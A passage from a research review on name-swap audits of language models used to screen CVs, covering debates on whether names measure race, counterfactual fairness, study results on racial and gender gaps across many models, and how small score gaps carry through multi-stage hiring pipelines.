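Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts much of this but still defends the causal reading of audits. A researcher testing whether buyers pay more for a painting because it is authentic can't turn a forgery into an original, but could describe a genuine painting as a forgery and see what people offer. The value of authenticity is a social convention, but authenticity is still distinct from the label. Similarly, an audit changes the name to one that the applicant would plausibly have had if she belonged to another race, which is also why Hannah is the wrong substitute for Emily.

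The method works only when the tester can isolate the signal. Weinberger describes a play that restaged a 2016 American presidential debate with the candidates' genders reversed. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton's smiling. A fairer test might have made him smile less, but then his gestures and tone would have needed adjusting too, with no obvious place to stop. A CV is much simpler, because it gives the reader few clues to the applicant's race other than the name. But Weinberger concedes that his account offers no way to separate race from class.

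In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025), Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues doubt that names, schools and neighbourhoods are all merely signals of race, because that would reduce race to little more than looks and ancestry. They treat race as a summary of more detailed features, as "red" is a summary of crimson and scarlet. If a bird trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson one, the thing's being crimson and its being red both explain the peck. Changing the name Greg to Jamal on a CV is then one way to change race, and changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university, is another. It makes sense to speak of the effect of race if such changes have roughly the same effect. Otherwise, someone has to decide how to combine their different effects.

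This lets testers check part of the philosophical dispute. Tonneau and colleagues found that the group a model favoured often depended on the cue used. Their models gave advice and did not screen CVs, but the result is a reason to describe a name-swap finding as an effect of race-coded names until other cues produce the same result. *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, a paper in the philosophy of science, goes further, arguing that the conditions for inferring a cause fail so often for race that researchers may reasonably withhold judgement.

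Mossé and colleagues also note that a matched CV may describe very few people with one of the names. For example, many people called Greg might have a given school and career, while very few people called Jamal do. Unequal treatment of the two would still matter to anyone who thinks these particular applicants deserve the same chance. But equal treatment would reveal little about how most applicants called Jamal are treated, because their CVs look different.

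### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have their own definition of what it means for a group to make no difference. According to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, a decision is fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For an applicant with features *x* in group *a*, and any other group *a*′, the condition is

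P(*Ŷ*ₐ = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*ₐ′ = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*),

where *Ŷ*ₐ′ is the prediction that the system would have made if the applicant had been in group *a*′. Working this out requires a causal model of how group membership affects the applicant's other features. A changed group can change the school, and the school can change the test score.

Suppose an applicant scored 70 on an aptitude test, and the causal model implies that members of her group lose five points through worse schooling. In the counterfactual world she scores 75. A program that accepts everyone above 72 rejects her but would have accepted her in the counterfactual world, so it violates the definition even if it never reads names. A name-swap test would not detect the violation, because both copies of her application show a score of 70.

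A program can also satisfy the definition but fail a name-swap test. If the program added five points for names typical of her group, and her name would have changed with her group, she would get 75 in both worlds, but a name-swap test would show a five-point bias.

A name swap comes closer to a looser version of counterfactual fairness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of a loan decision that stays the same when the applicant's race changes but no other attribute does. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes another approach, in which researchers examine each route from group to decision separately and allow only the effects they consider fair. A name-swap test measures the route from the name to the output and ignores the route through schooling. Statistics can't settle whether an employer should be held responsible for effects that come through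 schooling.

Researchers also disagree about how much the formal definition adds. Rosenblatt (2022) argued in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that counterfactual fairness amounts to selecting every group at the same rate. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it concerns individuals rather than group rates. A system with equal selection rates can still treat individuals unfairly, depending on which causal model is true. The data alone often can't identify that model, so any claim to have met the definition depends on the assumptions behind it.

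### People whose names do not fit

Gautam and colleagues object to using names as demographic labels at all. Nobody can know how often such labels are wrong without asking the people labeled, and errors are more common for some groups than others. In an evaluation they cite, covering nearly 20,000 social science authors, name-based software misidentified 55–75% of the people who called themselves Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who called themselves White, Chinese or Korean. Software that sorts everyone into male and female is wrong about nearly every non-binary person. The people affected can be misgendered in public or left out of statistics meant to reveal discrimination against them.

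How far this applies to a name-swap test depends on whether the applicants are real. Gautam and colleagues consider it acceptable to study what models associate with names, but unacceptable to draw conclusions about real people's identities from names alone. That rules out checking a company's hiring record by guessing each applicant's race. They call tests with invented applicants "marginally acceptable". An invented applicant named Lakisha has no real identity to misjudge, but the test still reinforces the idea that Black women have names like hers.

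Using only strongly coded names also limits the science, because it leaves out people whose names don't signal their group. A Black woman named Emily may avoid a penalty on her written application but face it at the interview, and a White man named Jamal may receive a penalty meant for someone else. Such lists usually leave out non-binary people altogether. Gautam and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who had changed their names had chosen a gender-neutral one. Testers could include such names and report their results separately instead of discarding them as uninformative.

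### What a name difference establishes

These objections don't undermine the basic finding. If a tester assigns different names to identical CVs and the scores consistently differ by more than the noise floor, the model has scored the same CV differently because of the name. That claim doesn't depend on a theory of race or an assumption about who the applicant is. Kohler-Hausmann and Weinberger could both accept it while disagreeing about why the result counts as discrimination.

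A difference between names is also enough to require an explanation from the employer. If the class objection is right, Tamika loses points because of a guess about her parents' education, even though her application lists her own. An employer might argue that class predicts performance, but would then have to defend marking down an applicant for a name her parents chose.

The cause still matters because it determines who else is affected. An applicant called Cleatus would be affected by a penalty for class but not by one for race. If the model penalizes rare names, the people affected include many immigrants and anyone whose parents invented their name.

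## What name-swap tests have found in hiring

Researchers published the first large tests of language models on CVs in 2024, and the results conflicted. One study found that models favoured White and male names, another that they favoured women and minorities, and a third that they favoured women but marked down Black men. The most recent tests mostly find small gaps or none.

### Matching CVs by embedding

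In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested screening that compares embeddings without producing a written opinion. They used 554 CVs and 571 job advertisements from public datasets, covering nine occupations from chief executive to secondary school teacher. They tested three embedding models, all built on Mistral 7B, a small open model.

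The researchers put a first name and the surname Williams, which is about as common among Black Americans as among White ones, at the top of each CV. For each job advertisement, they calculated the cosine similarity with every CV and selected the closest 10%. The pool contained equal numbers of CVs from each group, so a model unaffected by names should have selected equal numbers too. A chi-square test checks whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce. If a model selected 120 CVs with White names and 80 with Black names, when 100 of each were expected, the statistic would be 20²/100 + 20²/100 = 8, well above the threshold of 3.84, which McNemar's test also uses.

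The researchers ran this test for each occupation in each model. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Male names had an advantage in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. White men's names had an advantage over Black men's names in all 27 tests that compared them.

Each percentage is the share of tests in which one group was favored by a statistically significant margin, so 85.1% doesn't mean that White applicants took 85% of the places. With enough CVs, even a 52–48 split would be statistically significant. The chi-square test also treats every CV as separate evidence, although only 20 first names represented each combination of race and gender.

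The more serious problem is that the result depends on which names were chosen. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as common as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. They then repeated the race test with White names that were about as common as the Black ones, replacing names such as John and Joe with names such as Daniel and Spencer. In the repeated test, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. Later papers often quote the 85% figure without mentioning this reversal.

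The first result could still matter to real applicants. If White applicants tend to have more familiar names and a model favors such names, Black applicants lose places. But the experiment gives little reason to think that these models were responding to race as such. Some of the names were also odd choices. The Black men's names included Jackson and Abdul, and the White women's names included May and Hope, whose frequencies in ordinary text presumably include the month and the noun.

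### Real teachers and invented applicants

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, used the most realistic documents of any of these studies. Through a public records request, the researchers obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a CV and a recorded video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race or gender. They gave eight models available in early 2024 the job requirements, the CV and a transcript of the interview, and had each model write a summary and give a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

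Most of the models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat higher than White ones, and women somewhat higher than men. The differences were at most about 0.2 standard deviations, and the racial ones were smaller in the two models from the French company Mistral. Gaebler and colleagues tried to remove the pattern from one model, GPT-3.5, by rewording the instructions, adding a reminder of anti-discrimination rules, leaving out the interviews, and replacing the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, but it persisted after every change.

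The study also offers some evidence on whether models connect names with race when they read a full application, a question Tonneau and colleagues left open. When Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender, the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. This doesn't conflict with the low recognition rates for a first name in a short note, because here the models also had surnames, pronouns and several pages of other text, and the researchers asked them directly.

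In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 CVs for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew the work experience, education and skills at random from real distributions and gave each CV a name distinctive of one race and gender. GPT-3.5 scored the CVs from 0 to 100. Compared with similar White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower.

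A test of race alone would have missed most of this. Averaged over both genders, Black applicants scored 0.074 points lower than White applicants, which is not significant at the 5% level. The average difference was small because the advantage of Black women and the disadvantage of Black men nearly cancelled out.

GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of only 0.3 points out of 100 could mean that 6% of CVs moved by five points. If an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. An and colleagues estimated that, at that cutoff, Black men's chances of passing would be 1.4 percentage points lower than similar White men's, while White women's would be 1.4 points higher and Black women's 1.7 points higher.

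The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers summarised it in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) on the economics website VoxDev. All five models gave women higher scores. The article is inconsistent about how many models penalised Black men, with "most models" in one place and all five in another.

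### Fourteen models and a change of direction

Gao and colleagues set out to repeat the American field experiments with language models in place of employers, using names from the lists in those experiments. All 14 models judged the same 24,024 pairs of Black-coded and White-coded profiles. The researchers also compared men with women for 13 of the models, in 48,048 pairs.

The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A gap is positive when the model advanced more White-coded or male names and negative when it advanced more Black-coded or female names. An asterisk marks gaps that remain significant after correcting for the number of models.

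| Model | Released | Answered yes in the race test (%) | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91 | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25 | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48 | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | 42 | −3.01* | −0.84* |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nov 2024 | 52 | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jun 2025 | 40 | −0.37 | −0.03 |
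| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13 | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46 | −0.70* | −0.41* |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Nov 2025 | 58 | −0.40 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Feb 2026 | 49 | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78 | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Mar 2026 | 53 | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65 | −1.60* | −0.67* |

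(The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, apparently a slip for 2025.)

GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model that favoured White-coded names, and the only one that clearly favoured men. Every later model has a negative race gap, and seven of those gaps remain significant after the correction. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women before the correction, and nine still do after it. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal across generations. They suggest that post-training first reversed the bias and then, as methods improved, brought it closer to zero.

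The second half of this comparison is well supported, since thirteen models from eight developers, tested in the same way, showed no significant advantage for White-coded names. The first half depends on a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. Without it there is no reversal to explain, because the remaining models lean towards Black-coded names by different amounts.

The paper's second finding, that models favouring White-coded names tend to favour men, also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the two gaps works out at about 0.31, but without GPT-3.5-turbo it is −0.07. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap in favour of women and almost no racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-coded names and a modest one in favour of women. If a single feature of post-training produced both leanings, the two should be more closely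 correlated.

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points is almost identical to the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among American employers, but the two are hard to compare because those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91%. It rejected roughly 10% of the Black-coded names and 8% of the White-coded ones. Because it rejected so few applicants, these results may be a poor guide to how it would choose under a stricter rule.

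GPT-oss-120b answered yes to 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, even though the paper describes the same instructions and the same kind of profile for both. The paper does not explain this difference, which is far larger than any gap in the table.

### One model, three answers

Three of the studies tested some version of GPT-3.5, and they disagree about it.

| Study | Material and answer | Race | Gender |
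|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real teaching applications, rated 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants favoured | Women favoured |
| An and colleagues | Invented entry-level CVs, scored 0 to 100 | Black women ahead of White men, Black men behind | Women favoured |
| Gao and colleagues | Short invented profiles, yes or no | White applicants favoured | Men favoured |

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so the researchers may not all have tested the same version. But updates cannot explain every disagreement. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites two other CV-screening studies that tested the same dated version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found neither.

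For gender, the evidence against a simple reversal is fairly strong. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, on 120 real CVs. The models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, although most of them recommended lower pay for her. Gerszberg and colleagues had expected the opposite. So some models of the GPT-3.5 generation already favoured women in at least some tests, and Gao and colleagues' result for men is the exception.

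### Choosing between two CVs

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports the largest gender effect, from a test in which models had to choose between two candidates. Each of 22 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, read a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and had to pick the better candidate. It then saw the same CVs with the names exchanged, so any difference in quality between the CVs helped men and women equally. The experiment covered 70 professions and produced 30,690 usable decisions.

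The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 favoured women by a significant margin. The combined results also showed a significant preference for women in every profession except carpentry, where the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The preference tended to be stronger in professions that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48), so some of it may reflect stereotypes about who does which job. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, women's share rose to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and balanced the labels between men and women, the preference disappeared, as it should if the names had caused it.

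Rozado also had the models rate the same CVs one at a time, from 1 to 10. Women's average rating was only slightly higher, and no single model showed a significant difference. The models, CVs and names stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence that a test's format can change its result. A likely reason is that the models could give two CVs the same rating, but had to pick one when asked to choose between them.

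The order of the CVs mattered more than gender did. Models picked the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Because each pair was shown in both orders, a model that always chose the first CV would pick men and women equally often. Position effects therefore probably make the gender preference look weaker than it is in the choices where names had any influence.

Not all models prefer the first CV. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four recent open models on pairs of CVs in which one had better qualifications, and all four identified the better CV more often when it came second. Two models, Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first. A CV's position in the prompt could hurt an applicant more than any name effect in these studies.

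### Why the studies disagree

Rozado's comparison makes format the best-supported explanation for the disagreement over gender. Format is less well supported as an explanation for race, since Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable difference between ratings and rankings in hiring. It also cannot explain why Gaebler et al. and An et al. got different results for Black men, because both had GPT-3.5 assess one applicant at a time on a numerical scale.

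Only Wilson and Caliskan have tested the choice of names, and they did so once. Replacing one list of White names with another reversed the racial result. The other studies used different lists. Gao and colleagues took distinctive names from field experiments, while Rozado asked ChatGPT for popular ones. Nobody has yet run one model on one set of CVs with all of these lists, which would take little work and would show how much of the dispute is about names.

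In the same experiment, whether embedding models preferred White names depended on the list of names used. This undermines the idea that embedding models favour White applicants while chat models favour minorities. Such a difference would be plausible, because developers train chat models to avoid discriminatory answers and train embedding models only to place related texts close together, but embedding models would have to prefer White names consistently. A proper comparison would put the same names and CVs through both kinds of model.

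Researchers have partly tested whether more realistic prompts produce more bias, with mixed results. An and colleagues' findings held when they added real job advertisements, with and without an equal-opportunity statement. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three current models, tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, relaxing the instructions and adding language about cultural fit, but racial and gender effects stayed very small. However, some models that treat names equally in a bare prompt stop doing so once the prompt describes the company. Gao and colleagues' prompts were among the barest, giving the employer, job title, location and date but no description of the work.

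The wording of the advertisement can matter too. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Advertisements that used words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of women relative to men. The job titles changed along with the wording, for instance from Patient Care Coordinator to Senior Sales Strategist, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. The test for race kept the titles the same, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of non-White candidates. Because Kitahara and Yamaguchi stated each candidate's race or gender outright, their results show that context can bring out a bias, but not that a name would be enough to trigger it.

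Post-training is the most popular explanation and the least tested. Gao and colleagues infer it from the order in which companies released their models. An and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for some biases while introducing others, and Rozado leaves the question open. Testing the idea would require running the same hiring experiment on a model before and after post-training. None of these studies did this, although several companies publish both versions of their open models. The explanation may well be right, but for now it is a guess. It fits the results for later models but is hard to reconcile with the conflicting results for GPT-3.5.

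### Whether a model with no gap is judging the CV

A model that gave every applicant 85 out of 100 would pass any name-swap test but would be useless. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, therefore tested eight AI platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, for both bias and basic competence. Some platforms had faster and slower versions, which brought the total to 13 systems.

The bias test scored three CVs, each for a different job, with Black, Hispanic and White names and with the name blacked out. The score differences had no consistent direction. On a CV for a human resources post, the fast version of Gemini scored CVs with White men's names 14.9 points lower than the nameless CV and those with Black men's names 5.3 points lower. The slow version scored those with Black men's names 6.4 points lower and those with White men's names 1.6 points lower. Because the test used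 only three CVs and three first names for each combination of race and gender, results like these reflect the particular CVs and names more than the groups.

The fast version of Grok looked like the fairest system, but its scores did not reflect whether a candidate suited the job. On two of the three CVs, its average score was the same for every group and for the version without a name. Webster then gave each system CVs written for the wrong job. For the HR post, Grok gave 92 to the HR manager, 92 to someone whose career was in call centres and 89 to a finance specialist, while ChatGPT's fast version gave them 83, 61 and 24. Whether a CV matched the job explained none of the variation in Grok's scores and 79% of the variation in ChatGPT's.

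Grok took some account of the CVs, since it scored the three differently when each was paired with its own job. But its equal treatment of names meant little if it could not tell an HR manager from a finance specialist, because equal scores are evidence of fairness only if the model gives different scores when qualifications differ. The test checked only for a minimum level of ability and used systems from mid-2025, so it doesn't show what current versions of Grok can do.

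A yes-or-no answer that barely responds to missing qualifications may also miss a modest penalty for a name. Roy and colleagues wrote CVs for 14 jobs in India and then deleted evidence of one, two or three required qualifications. With three missing, Nemotron 3 Ultra lowered its score out of 100 in all 14 jobs but became less likely to shortlist the candidate in only two. MiniMax-M3 became less likely to shortlist the candidate in five. Gao and colleagues compensated for this low sensitivity by using tens of thousands of pairs, but they did not report whether their models advanced stronger candidates more often than weaker ones.

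*Minimal But Conditional* did include such a check, and its three models responded to genuine differences in quality, which makes its near-zero results for race and gender more convincing.

### Newer models, Indian names and age

Roy and colleagues published one of the most recent audits in November 2026. They tested 400 first names, with 40 men's and 40 women's names from each of five groups: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-oss-120b showed no significant differences in score between any of the groups. Gao and colleagues also found no racial gap in GPT-oss-120b, using a quite different test. Nemotron 3 Ultra showed 29 significant differences. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Because results vary this much by model, an employer choosing between these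 four would learn little from a general claim about AI and names.

Most of the evidence concerns American names, but discrimination elsewhere can have a different basis, such as caste in India, which a surname can indicate. Roy and colleagues compared surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames. They found no significant overall effect on scores or shortlisting in any of the four models they tested.

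The same CV sometimes received very different scores under different names. GPT-oss-120b gave one weakened IT CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is on the Scheduled Caste and Tribe list, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, whose surname is not. The researchers found such examples by searching the results afterwards, and others went the opposite way, so they suggest instability more than bias against a caste, though an applicant given the lower score may be harmed either way.

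*Invisible Filters* (2025) reached a similar result with transcripts of Indian job interviews. Names that signalled different regions and castes did not significantly affect the scores that four models gave, and a small gender effect did not hold up in follow-up comparisons. With 400 data points, the study could have missed small effects. Roy and colleagues also cite work by Zaveri and Shah that found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often, so the Indian evidence is limited and mixed.

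Age is the largest gap in this research. None of these experiments used first names to suggest that an applicant was old or young, and Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair. The nearest evidence comes from other methods. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether they agreed with general statements about the workplace, and nine leaned towards hiring older workers over younger ones. Those answers may not match how the models would score CVs.

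*Minimal But Conditional* found a preference for applicants who seemed more experienced, but most of it came from how the researchers had built the CVs. A modest effect remained when the instructions were casual. The preference could have been mistaken for a bias in favour of age, because a CV that makes someone look older usually gives them more experience as well. Any test of age has to deal with this problem. A first name such as Deloris signals age without adding experience, but it sounds unusual on the CV of anyone young enough to be applying for an entry-level job.

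## How a name effect passes through a screening pipeline

Most name-swap tests examine only one model's score or verdict. A real application goes through several programs and usually a human reader before anyone gets an interview. The fourth premise in the argument from names to unequal decisions is that a name effect survives into the actual decision, and whether it does depends on what happens at each of these steps.

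### Where the name is at each stage

Suppose Lakisha Washington applies for a job on a company's website. The first program to handle her CV is a **parser**, which sorts the text into fields such as name, contact details, jobs and skills. The employer needs her name to reply to her, so it has to be present at this stage. Whether it can affect later stages depends on which fields the parser passes on. Her email address may also contain her name, so a system that drops only the name field can still send her name to the next program.

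At the **matching** stage, software compares the CV with the job advertisement. If it makes an embedding of the whole CV, the name can slightly change the similarity score. If it uses only selected fields that exclude the name, the name cannot affect the score. ADP, a large payroll and human resources company, describes a tool of the second kind in *Profile Relevance FAQ's* (2026). The tool compares experience, job titles and skills, partly with an embedding model from OpenAI, and ADP states that it does not extract or use the applicant's name. Recruiters see a rating from "excellent match" to "low match".

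A language model may then **score** the CV. Employ, whose products include the recruiting systems Lever and JazzHR, explains in its *Talent Fit AI Brief* that its software removes identifying details from the CV, then sends it to another company's language model, which decides whether the candidate suits the job and gives reasons. Employ may switch models without telling its customers, so a customer's name-swap test could go out of date unnoticed.

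If a model summarises the CV, the name can affect the wording even when the summary leaves the name out. If it ranks several CVs side by side, the name on one can change the places of the others. If software lists candidates in the prompt in order of their matching scores, a small name effect in matching could also move a candidate up or down the list, and in Rozado's experiment position mattered more than gender.

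At the **human review** stage, the recruiter normally sees the name, even if it was hidden from the model. Some employers hide it from recruiters too, and the software company iCIMS offers a feature that blocks personal identifiers when hiring teams read a CV. This does not by itself hide the name from a model.

Estimates of how common these tools are vary widely. SHRM, an American association for HR professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*, and 39% said their HR departments used AI, while 27% reported using it in recruiting. An SHRM article on AI in HR lists screening and matching CVs among the most common uses in recruiting. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. This estimate is not directly comparable with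 SHRM's figures, since a keyword filter is an algorithm but many HR professionals would not call it AI.

Most employers report keeping a person involved. The University of Michigan's *Resume Screening* guidance lets staff use AI to summarise CVs and compare them with a job's requirements, but leaves decisions to them. In a 2026 survey of hiring managers, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, 6% said AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Another 19% said it screened out some candidates using rules set by people.

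These figures do not separate language models from other software, or show how often applicants' names reach a model. ADP and Employ say their models do not receive names, but both companies are describing their own products. An employer who pastes CVs into a general-purpose chatbot sends the names too, unless someone deletes them first. There seems to be no public count of how often that happens.

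### What a threshold does to a small gap

Suppose a model's scores for two equally qualified groups follow the same bell curve, the normal distribution, except that their names raise one group's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. The selection-rate ratio is one group's rate of selection divided by that of the most-selected group. For a threshold *t* standard deviations above the lower group's average, it is

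ratio = [1 − Φ(*t*)] / [1 − Φ(*t* − 0.1)],

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *t*.

| Lower group passing (%) | Higher group passing (%) | Gap (percentage points) | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.0 | 4.0 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 11.9 | 1.9 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.77 |

As the score threshold rises, the gap between the two groups' selection rates shrinks in percentage points, but the ratio of the lower rate to the higher one falls. Few applicants in either group have very high scores, so the extra applicants that the shift pushes over the threshold make up a larger proportion of those selected. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and the same model with the same bias could fall above or below 0.8 depending on how many people the employer wants to interview.

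A tenth of a standard deviation is about half the largest difference that Gaebler and colleagues found, but it would be unusually large for the newest models.

Real scores are also less smooth than a bell curve. When a model mostly gives multiples of five, as GPT-3.5 did, raising the threshold from 80 to 81 removes everyone who scored 80, while raising it from 81 to 85 removes almost nobody.

When a company's test passes about four-fifths of applicants, its selection ratio is a poor guide to what happens when an employer interviews only the top few. In ADP's internal test on more than 48,000 CVs, 81.2% of women and 83.4% of men counted as selected, so the women's rate was 0.97 times the men's. If the underlying scores were normally distributed with the same spread, those rates would imply a difference of about 0.085 standard deviations. With that difference, the ratio would fall to about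 0.86 at a threshold that only 10% of women passed. The men and women had different CVs, so the difference is not a name effect.

### When several stages add up or cancel out

Suppose an application has to pass three stages that judge unrelated qualities. Each stage passes half of the lower-scoring group, and the other group's names add a tenth of a standard deviation to their scores at each stage. Then 12.5% of the lower group and 15.7% of the higher group pass all three, a ratio of 0.79. A single stage with the same bias that passed 12.5% of the lower group would have a ratio of 0.85. The disparity is larger with three stages in this example because the name affects the application's score three times.

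If the software instead reuses one score and raises the threshold at each stage, the name affects the score only once, and the final ratio is 0.85 however many stages there are.

A later stage can even erase the gap in pass rates between the two groups. For example, two stages might judge the same quality. The first favours one group's names and passes about half of applicants, while the second ignores names and takes only the best tenth. The first stage's bias lets in some extra applicants from the favoured group whose quality is slightly below average. The second stage rejects all of them, so the two groups end up with equal rates. Biased early screening does lasting harm when the later stages judge something different, or when the first stage is the strict one.

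Opposite biases at different stages can cancel out in the group totals. In the experiment by Kline and colleagues, American employers contacted applicants with Black names at 0.92 times the rate of those with White names. If a model earlier in the pipeline favoured Black names by the same proportion, the two groups could end up with equal contact rates. Individuals would still be treated unequally, because the White-named applicants the model rejected would not benefit from the recruiters' later preference for White names. An auditor who compared only the applicants with the final interview list would miss the bias at both stages.

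### When a model writes the summary

In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues examined the summarising stage. They built 1,073 artificial CVs from realistic career paths, with job duties copied from a US government database of occupations. They then paired the CVs with real job advertisements. Each CV appeared under eight names, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B) summarised every version twice, producing 982,656 summaries.

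Each summary had four sentences. The first three had to describe the applicant's experience using only facts from the CV, and the fourth had to explain how that experience suited the job. The models were also told to leave out the name and refer to the applicant as "they", and nearly always did.

The length and tone of the factual sentences, and the kinds of duties they mentioned, hardly changed with the name. Fact-checking software found that the CV generally supported these sentences under every name, although the software's confidence varied, especially for GPT-4o-mini's third sentence. One of the researchers checked 50 of the third sentences that the software had marked as doubtful. Of these, 40 were acceptable paraphrases and three contained invented facts or skills.

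The fourth sentence, which evaluated the applicant, varied more. Nghiem and colleagues used software to rate how strongly each version portrayed the applicant as taking initiative. They called a change in this rating unusually large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between two runs under the same name, so reruns produced such changes 5% of the time. Swapping names produced them nearly 10% of the time for the most affected pairs of groups in Gemma, but only slightly more than 5% of the time in GPT-4o-mini. Large changes raised and lowered the rating about equally often.

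In one example, Llama summarised the same CV for a chief executive's job under two names. Under an Asian woman's name, it wrote that the applicant had the ability to direct staff and work with the board. Under a Black man's name, it listed staff management and responsibility for finances. The software rated the first summary at 0.08 for initiative and the second at 0.90. Many recruiters would see a much smaller difference, so these ratings may exaggerate how much the wording matters to a human reader.

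Swaps between races caused large changes more often than swaps within a race, while the difference in length between two names had no effect. The researchers concluded that the models were responding to the groups the names suggest. But they gave all the names in a racial group the same surname, so a swap between races changed both the first name and the surname, while a swap within a race changed only the first name. Changing more of the text could explain at least some of the difference between the two kinds of swap.

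Most of the summaries that changed a lot when the name changed also changed a lot when the researchers reran the model with the same name. This was true for 72–88% of the CVs with an unusually large change between names, compared with the 18–21% expected if the two kinds of change were unrelated. An employer could therefore find about three-quarters of these cases by running each CV twice and sending the unstable ones to a person, without having to guess anyone's race.

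Nghiem and colleagues tested whether the wording affected decisions by having GPT-4o-mini and Gemma act as hiring managers and rate applicants' fit from 1 to 10. The models read the full CV, the whole summary or only the summary's fourth sentence. The table gives the results for summaries written by Gemma, with flips counted at a threshold of 6.

| What the judge read | Largest gap between group averages, GPT-4o-mini as judge (points) | Flips, GPT-4o-mini as judge (%) | Flips, Gemma as judge (%) |
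|---|---|---|---|
| Full CV | 0.17 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Fourth sentence only | 0.04 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| Whole summary | 0.02 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

With full CVs, GPT-4o-mini gave Black and Hispanic women the highest average scores and White men the lowest. With only the fourth sentence, the gap between groups nearly disappeared, but individual decisions flipped more often. The researchers describe this as a shift from directional bias to symmetric instability. An audit that compared only group averages would have missed the instability.

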